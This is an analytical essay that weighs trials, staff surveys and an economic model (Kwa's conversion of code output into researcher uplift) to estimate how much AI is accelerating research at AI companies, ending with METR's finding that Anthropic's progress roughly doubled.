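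A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad discusses, shows how this bears on builders:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of improvement takes. Bostrom argued for an intelligence explosion because he expected effort to be high and recalcitrance low. Thorstad finds the evidence for low recalcitrance too weak. If AI triples the effective effort of everyone at a company while the next improvement becomes three times as hard to find, the company progresses at the same rate as before, even though its researchers are three times as effective.

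Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by pointing to evolution. Natural selection acted on human ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and it doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step up in intelligence. He calls this reasoning by analogy, and it is weak evidence about AI research, since nobody knows whether engineers face the same sort of search. Moore's law is a better reply, even though it is Thorstad's own example. Transistor counts kept doubling for four decades while ideas became harder to find, because research effort grew to match. The industry had to add people and factories to supply that effort. If AI can supply it instead, and each generation supplies more, the effort might grow faster than the difficulty.

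Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become many orders of magnitude more capable. He also concedes that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know now. Research on the next few generations of models, with people still doing part of the work, may well stay within that range.

His argument implies that each point on a capability index will take more research effort than the last, and that companies will need more and more help from AI just to keep up their pace. A steady pace could therefore mean that AI adds little, or that it adds a lot but harder problems offset the gain. Comparing researchers who do similar work with and without AI is one way to tell which is true.

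## What trials and surveys find about individual researchers

In an early trial at Google in the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's software engineers a complex programming task and let a random selection of them use three AI features (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers with the AI features spent about 21 percent less time on the task than those without, although the confidence interval was wide.

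In experiments like this one, the experimenters choose the task, so the results may not carry over to people's ordinary work. In another experiment, developers with AI were 56 percent faster at building a very basic web server. That job takes no knowledge of an existing program, and a language model's training data probably includes many similar servers.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

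In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested AI on real work instead. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. In one case, a function for splitting text into sentences was turning "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

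The developers described every job before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick out the jobs that suited AI and do only those with it. When they could use AI, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They completed 246 jobs. METR measured the effect of AI as a change in average completion time:

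change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. In the raw averages they took 34 percent longer, but the jobs in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the lower figure corrects for that. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, but a large speedup for this group is implausible.

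The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent, though they had actually taken 19 percent longer. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent. The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was about AI rather than estimating in general. Saving 20 percent of the time would have meant working 1.25 times as fast, but taking 19 percent longer meant working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

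Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that the trial wasn't blind, since everyone knew which jobs allowed AI. The developers reported their own times, so this knowledge could have biased the results. But they thought AI was helping them, so any unconscious bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

Becker and colleagues used interviews, surveys and screen recordings to examine 21 possible causes, and found evidence for five:

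- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI performed worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.
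- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from years on a project.

With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. The evidence was against six other explanations, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor, and was unclear for the remaining ten. One of those ten was that developers accepted working more slowly because it was easier, since some found the work less tiring with AI. Sixteen developers are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

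The developers also wrote 47 percent more code, relative to the expected length of the job, when they could use AI. Anyone judging them by the amount of code would have concluded that AI was speeding them up. For the same reason, the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic is weak evidence by itself about research there, and METR (2026) warns in a July note that code production is difficult to translate into research productivity.

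The trial is now largely outdated as a measure of what AI can do, because models have improved greatly since. It was also a hard test for AI. Becker and colleagues thought large speedups were possible on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and people who build AI often do both kinds of work. The gap between how much people thought AI helped them and how much it did is harder to dismiss, because nearly all the later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

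### Why the repeat failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using the same method with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) explains that the results are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

Some developers refused to take part. Others joined but held back the jobs they most wanted to do with AI. When METR asked, 30 to 50 percent said they had done this. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, in case the coin flip ruled out AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

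METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it less worthwhile to accept a slow day's work. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, turning to another job while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

For the returning developers, the raw estimate was that AI cut completion time by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits, it was a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. The central estimates imply that the two groups worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

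These figures are probably too low. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves only 10 percent of the time on eight of them, but cuts each of the other two to 24 minutes. Across all ten jobs, AI saves 26 percent of the time. If the developer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10 percent.

Unfinished work could add to this bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a job if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those jobs. If they abandoned the longest ones, the jobs they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it is.

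METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Some developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI, so they clearly value AI a great deal. But this isn't reliable evidence that AI speeds them up, because the developers in the first trial also valued AI while it was slowing them down.

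### More speed than value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much they gained from AI. Respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

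Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more useful the person's work has become, by their own or their team's standards. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress. In its example of how much the two can differ, a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. AI doesn't speed up anything else she does. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so by the speed measure AI made her 3.9 times as fast.

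But without AI, she would never have spent 120 hours on that website. She would have spent the 4 hours on her main research. If the website is worth as much to her team as 6 hours of that research, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 hours of research to 42, a factor of 1.05.

The gap depends on which tasks a person has in mind. Someone who pictures the tasks she does now will tend to give too high an answer, because she took on many of them because AI made them easier. Picturing the tasks she would have chosen without AI will tend to make her answer too low, since it leaves out useful work that only became worth doing with AI. Such work is common. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and scientists in 2025, about 27 percent of the projects they did with Claude would otherwise never have started, according to Inc. Russia. A speed figure is calculated as if someone would have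 done all of those projects by hand.

Value is a better measure but harder to estimate. METR asked people how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they could have produced in a month without AI. Someone who could have produced half the value should need about two months to produce all of it, but the answers to the last two questions didn't line up as METR had intended.

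The sample was probably not typical either. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing how badly people had misjudged AI in 2025 may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but adds that its staff may also do different work.

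The respondents also gave a median estimate of 1.3 for their gain a year earlier, in March 2025. METR notes that this is consistent with earlier surveys and with what the developers in its first trial expected. Those developers also believed they had gained about this much when their measured speed was 0.84. The survey respondents did different work and may have gained more, but the matching estimates show only that people in both studies had similar impressions of AI.

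### From 2 to 12 inside Anthropic

The highest self-reported figures come from people who build AI. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a document that Anthropic published with one of its earlier models. Staff who used AI heavily reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, so a few very high answers pulled up the average.

A spring 2026 poll of about 130 Anthropic employees put the productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4x. A writer at Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, responded that if Mythos had actually made employees that much more productive, he would expect advanced AI much sooner. He asked Anthropic to state publicly and precisely how large it thinks the speedup is, and suggested an outside survey of the staff as an alternative.

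By October the figure had reached 12, which The Indian Express says was double the gain people had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. On these figures, the benefit of AI tripled in about half a year.

METR called the polls behind the figure of 12 very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and saw internal surveys broken down by team. Staff reported dramatic gains that METR found "challenging to interpret", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

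Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's earlier surveys also had problems. One from early 2026 asked staff whether a model could do the job of a junior researcher, and Anthropic based its main conclusion on the answers of 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its review of the same risk report, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

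A sincere answer of 12 could still be far too high as a measure of value. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the interpretation most likely to produce an inflated estimate. Running many agents at once may make the speedup seem even larger. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour days' worth of agent work per person per day in October 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. More than a tenth of them ran at least 16 agents at once. Someone managing that much work could easily feel twelve times as productive, whether or not most of it matters to the research.

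### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

To avoid direct estimates, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. There were 101 respondents, according to the iXBT article.

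The second answer implies a rough productivity gain. If a team of ten would give up at most four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much to it as ten without, so each person does about 1.7 times as much with agents. This figure is closer to parallel uplift than to serial uplift, because it compares AI with extra colleagues. A team whose members were really 12 times as productive with AI should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 people.

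The answer about computing power is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how much the team's progress is limited by chips. A team that is already waiting for chips might refuse to give up many of them even if its agents save everyone a lot of time.

Both trades were hypothetical, and people may have had other reasons for their answers. They may like their colleagues, or expect them to have ideas that take longer than three months to produce results, either of which would make agents look less valuable than they are. On the other hand, people may be readier to give up colleagues in a hypothetical trade than in a real one. METR had similar difficulties when it asked people what share of their salary they would pay to keep AI for a month. The median was 29 percent, but some offered more than they earned. Most of the benefit of a worker's AI also goes to the employer, so what the worker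 would pay is a poor measure of its full value.

In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This is strong evidence about the direction of the gain but little evidence about its size, because a researcher who finds the new model slightly more useful gives the same answer as one who finds it ten times more useful. Some may also prefer the model because it is available at any hour and doesn't need meetings.

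Researchers' behavior can be more informative than their answers to hypothetical questions. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken them over. The researchers were evidently getting useful answers from their agents, at least for troubleshooting.

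OpenAI also lets its researchers spend heavily on AI agents. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But the researchers don't pay for it, and OpenAI's costs may be lower than its list prices. The spending shows that the company expects a large benefit, but it isn't evidence that the company gets one.

### A plausible range

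For the technical workers in METR's survey, a gain in useful output of about 1.3 to 3 times seems plausible as of spring 2026. The lower figure is 2, the highest of the three median answers about value, divided by 1.5, the factor by which developers had overestimated their speed a year earlier. The upper figure is the median answer about speed, which probably overstates the gain in value.

Both limits are rough. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate AI by a factor of 1.5. They may have become better judges with practice, or worse ones now that they supervise several agents at once. Some individuals will fall well outside the range.

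Researchers at the leading companies may gain more than this now, because they have newer models, some unreleased, and can use them almost without limit. The 1.7 implied by OpenAI's headcount question is within the range and may be an underestimate. So far, only quick polls support a factor of 12. The evidence doesn't rule out a gain well above 3 for some AI builders, but no trial has measured one.

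### What a sound trial would need

Experimenters running a new trial would have to persuade people to work without AI, which becomes more expensive as AI improves. If a job takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, someone has to pay for the extra 18 hours. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Experimenters would also have to track every job a developer submits, including abandoned ones, or the longest unaided jobs would drop out of the comparison.

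METR could choose the tasks itself, which would stop people from holding back their best ones, but this would bring back the artificial tasks it tried to get away from in 2025. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would make it easier to study people who run several agents at once, because the experimenters could compare everything a person achieved in a month without dividing up the hours. However, more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need many more participants to detect the same effect.

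Time alone is no longer an adequate measure. Reviewers who don't know which work involved AI would have to judge some time later how useful the work was, because an experiment's value often isn't clear when it finishes. A trial measuring researcher uplift would also have to give both groups the same computing power. Otherwise the researchers with AI might run more experiments just because they used more chips.

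METR recommends that surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that they give priority to managers or people who study productivity over the researchers themselves. It also suggests following through on the question about giving up AI by taking away some respondents' access for a month, so that people have a reason to think carefully before they answer.

An AI company could also compare its newest model with last year's instead of with no AI. Far fewer researchers would refuse to work with a slightly older model than with none, and the company could randomly assign the two models within the same teams. The trial would measure the gain from one year of improvement instead of the total gain from AI, but repeating it with each new model would show whether that gain was growing.

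## How faster coding turns into more research

Until someone runs such a trial, we can estimate the gain by working backwards from the amount of code staff produce, which companies already count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were merging 8 times as much finished code per day into its shared codebase as they did in an earlier baseline period. The company gives that period as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, and Kwa takes it to be 2021 to 2024. The last two baselines are nearly equivalent because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

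Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa tried to work out by how much, and published his answer in July 2026 in METR's *Notes*, a series METR describes as rough research updates and speculation. He starts by assuming that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code, and that AI helps only with coding.

### If nothing can replace the rest of the job

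Suppose each of a researcher's projects takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues, and extra code can't replace any of that other work. In a 40-hour week, she finishes one project. If AI makes the coding instant, she can finish two, but no more, because each project still takes 20 hours of other work.

If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, faster coding can raise her output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.5, her output can at most double.

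The same limit applies to the amount of code, because two projects need only twice as much code as one. Kwa points out that an eightfold rise would then be impossible. Either code can replace some of the other work, or people at Anthropic are writing a lot of code that does little for research. Kwa's main results depend on the first explanation, and his critics mostly favour the second.

### If code can replace some of it

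Code can clearly replace some thought. A researcher who can't tell which of five designs will work best may think about it for a week, or she may have AI build all five and test them. Economists often describe this kind of partial replacement with a formula called the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If the amount of other work stays the same and code rises by a factor of M, the researcher uplift is simply

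uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, so eight times the code gives about 2.83 times the research. The increase is less than eightfold because each extra batch of code adds less research than the one before.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also implies that people keep dividing their time as they did before. AI lets them produce more code per hour, but each new piece of code is less valuable because they already have more of it, and these two effects on the value of an hour of coding cancel exactly. The researcher still codes for 20 hours a week, so her coding speedup is 8 as well.

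That exact balance is a special case. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is a number saying how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and the strict limit applies. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. At high values they are more like butter and margarine, Kwa's example of two things that can largely replace each other. For any value other than 1, his formula is

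uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where g is the coding speedup. Anthropic hasn't published g, but it is tied to the rise in code output, which the company has published:

M = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

The case σ = 2 is easy to check by hand. A coding speedup of 4.83 gives an uplift of 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5, or about 2.91, and 4.83² divided by 2.91 is 8, as it should be. These are some of the other values that Kwa calculated for M = 8 and β = 0.5:

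| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The rows describe very different working weeks. At σ = 0.5, the researcher codes for about 7 hours at more than 23 times her old speed and spends the other 33 hours on everything else. At σ = 2, she codes for 33 hours at less than five times her old speed. In both cases she writes eight times as much code as before, and the uplift is close to 2.8.

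Kwa concludes from the table that the elasticity σ is at least 0.5, because he finds it hard to believe that people at Anthropic code more than 23 times as fast as they used to, or that they now spend less than 17 percent of their time coding.

### Why the answer hardly moves, and why it now does

A higher elasticity implies that more of the extra code came from extra hours of coding, and so that AI sped up each hour by less, which lowers the estimated uplift. But it also means that the extra code can replace more of the other work, which makes the code more valuable and raises the estimate.

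When the elasticity σ is near 1, the first effect is proportional to ln M, where M is the factor by which code increased, and the second to (ln M)²/2. The two are equal when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so uplift stays within 3 percent of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

This was a coincidence, and it probably lasted only a few months. Anthropic later disclosed in a stock market filing that the code contributed per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At M = 45, the second effect is nearly twice as large as the first. Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12.2 at σ = 2, so the choice of elasticity, which hardly mattered in the spring, now changes the estimate by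 a factor of three.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the generated code is used without human editing. Code per person had risen from 5.8 to 8 times the baseline between the first and second quarters, so a jump to 45 in the third would be a sharp break. It would also be hard to explain as useful code, because at σ = 0.5, for example, people would have to be coding about 550 times as fast as in 2024. Much of the increase is probably code that wasn't needed, so the older figure is a better basis for an estimate.

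### How much of the job was coding?

Kwa keeps β at 0.5 throughout, because that is roughly the middle of what people tell him is reasonable. He says he is quite unsure of it and that a fuller analysis should vary it. Doing so changes the result much more than varying the elasticity does:

| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
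| 0.3 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 0.7 | 4.31 | 4.29 | 4.50 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift above 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of a person's time. That is very likely for an engineer who maintains training software, but less likely for a researcher who mostly designs experiments and interprets results. Anthropic's figure is an average over everyone who contributes code, so it probably mixes people with quite different values of β.

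Companies could settle much of this by recording how their staff spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, along with 13 other measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. Old records would give β, and new ones would narrow down σ, which is close to 1 if people at Anthropic still code for about half the week and higher if they now code for most of it.

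It would still be hard to decide what counts as coding. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents. It estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An hour spent reading an agent's code could count as coding or as the judgement that is supposed to limit the gains from faster coding, and the estimate of σ depends on how that hour is classified.

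### Code that matters and code that doesn't

The calculation so far treats all code alike, but AI probably helps more with a script that draws a chart than with the code for a large training run, where a mistake could waste weeks of computing time. Kwa therefore built a second version of his model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code.

He assumes that the coding speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI makes people 27 times as fast at throwaway scripts, it makes them only 3 times as fast at code that matters. He also assumes that the two kinds can't easily replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and keeps Cobb-Douglas for the choice between coding and other work. He then looks for the speedups that would produce eight times as many lines in total:

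| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the middle row, eight times as many lines are worth only about 6.2 times as much, because many of the extra lines are low-stakes. Uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49. Kwa rejects shares below 30 percent because they would require a speedup of more than 45 times on low-stakes code. He rejects shares above 90 percent because reviewing code and running large experiments have always taken up a good part of the work. The remaining shares give an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, which is lower than in the first model but still above 2.

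This version seems to contain a small mistake. Kwa says Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Both of his models assume that researchers divide their time in the best way before and after AI. But at a low-stakes share of 90 percent, his formula for the value of code implies that they would have achieved more before AI by cutting that share to 75 percent. The formula fits the assumption only at a share of 50 percent. Weighting it so that the original division of time was the best one gives an uplift of 2.76 at a 90 percent share and 2.40 at 30 percent. The range barely changes, but the order reverses, and people who used to write mostly low-stakes code now gain the most.

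### Longer code, idle code and enjoyable code

The estimate assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa could compare the code added with and without AI for 10 of the developers in METR's 2025 trial, and the jobs done with AI had about 1.83 times as many lines (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Those developers used much older models than Anthropic uses now.

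If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor of 1.83, then useful code has risen by a factor of 8/1.83, or about 4.4. Cobb-Douglas then gives an uplift of 2.09, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. This one correction, which is of plausible size, lowers the estimate to about 2.

Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of it. The switch from human to AI code therefore can't explain the later rise to 8, unless newer models write more verbose code than older ones, and he has heard that the difference is small. He accepts that code might get more verbose once people are too busy to read it. A test proposed in the discussion under his post would help settle the question. One could take large samples of human and AI code, have a model delete every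 line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much is left.

Some AI-written code does something new that is hardly worth doing. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and once to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that such code still has some value. If a job would take 25 hours by hand, and someone who can do it in one hour with AI thinks that hour well spent, the result should be worth at least one hour of ordinary work, though that is only a twenty-fifth of what the job's length suggests. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code, because so much of it would have very low value.

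One reader of Kwa's post, who writes code with agents, said the main bottleneck was now good product ideas. His team could test more ideas for less money, but found good ones about as often as before. Another reader suspected that most of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code, its coding agent. That code may increase sales enough to be worth writing, but it adds little to research.

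People may also code more than they should because they enjoy it. The developers in METR's trial kept choosing AI while it was slowing them down, and Kwa readily believes that writing code has become more fun. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, but a commenter thought employees might still be drawn to that number because it is so easy to see, especially when the company publishes it.

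Kwa reasons that people at Anthropic wouldn't waste their time, so if they are producing eight times as much code, code must be able to replace a good deal of other work. Probably the best objection, raised by one reader, is that the same facts support the opposite conclusion. Anyone confident that code can't replace much of the other work should infer that people are spending their time badly. The eightfold increase is consistent with both readings, and writing too much code becomes a more likely mistake as code gets easier to produce.

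Eight is also a mean across contributors, so we can't infer a typical contributor's increase from it. Imagine ten people, nine of whom write as much code as before while the tenth runs many agents and writes 71 times as much. The mean rise is still 8, but nine people have gained nothing and the tenth has an uplift of about 8.4 under Cobb-Douglas, so the average uplift is 1.74 instead of 2.83. Real teams are surely less uneven, but any unevenness of this kind lowers the estimate.

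Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one number. He reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". A 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of about 1.6 times under Cobb-Douglas.

Kwa's assumption that AI gives no help outside coding makes his estimate too low. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI now at least collaborates in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work. If AI makes the non-coding half of the job only 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The same help would raise Rush's figure from 1.6 to 1.8.

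Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. A range of 1.5 to 3 for the spring of 2026 seems easier to defend. The lower end allows for Rush's corrections, and the upper end allows for some help outside coding. The true uplift would be below this range if β is low, and far above it only if β is high or AI helps much more with the rest of the job.

### From uplift to the pace of research

Kwa converts uplift into research speedup with a formula that Greenblatt proposed in April 2026, again of the Cobb-Douglas kind:

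research speedup = uplift^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If everyone works three times as fast and has three times as many chips for experiments, research goes three times as fast. If the number of chips stays the same, the second term is 1, so an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa therefore sees no conflict between his estimate and Anthropic's statement in April that AI had brought it "well short of" a doubling in pace. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as dramatic acceleration.

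The exponents are informed guesses. Redwood Research also considers it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power, or the reverse. If the labour exponent were 0.7, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would be enough to double the pace. If it were 0.3, the same uplift would give a speedup of only 1.37, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 10.

Greenblatt includes a further step that Kwa leaves out. Faster research improves the methods for building models, but he attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't provide. On that view only two-thirds of progress speeds up:

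overall speedup = 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51

Doubling the overall pace then takes an uplift of about 5.3 instead of 3.5. This version is closer to what research speedup means for a whole company, and it makes Kwa's result look much less dramatic. Greenblatt guessed at the time that the uplift was 1.55, which gives an overall speedup of just under 1.2.

Chips may also be harder to replace than a Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that starts from a study of American manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the elasticity were the same for researchers and chips, then with Greenblatt's weights an uplift of 2.83 would still speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. But without more chips, research could never go more than about 6 times as fast,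 even if the staff worked infinitely fast. Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. It matters little for estimates of what AI adds today, but a great deal for forecasts in which AI takes over nearly all the work.

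## Whether AI progress has sped up and whether the speedup will feed itself

If AI is making the people who build it much more productive, their companies' models should be improving faster than before, unless the problems have become hard enough to offset the gain. Anthropic is the best company to check, because METR has seen much of its internal data.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to a list that thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, the history of improvements in training efficiency, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work,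 although AI companies give it access to their models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to a passage Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

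This estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which the released models alone might suggest. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

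Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a little wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for the scatter of the scores, not for doubt about what the index measures. METR's team disagreed about the evidence, though most of those on the project settled on a doubling.

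A doubling is more remarkable than it sounds. METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Other inputs would have to grow very fast to make up for both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at METR and several universities, collects estimates that let us put rough numbers on this. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 every year. The index rises by a fixed number of points each time this product doubles, so doubling its yearly gain takes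 a factor of 13.5², or about 182. If training compute still grows 4.5 times a year, methods have to supply a factor of about 40 instead of 3, which means that research on methods is going about 3.4 times as fast as before.

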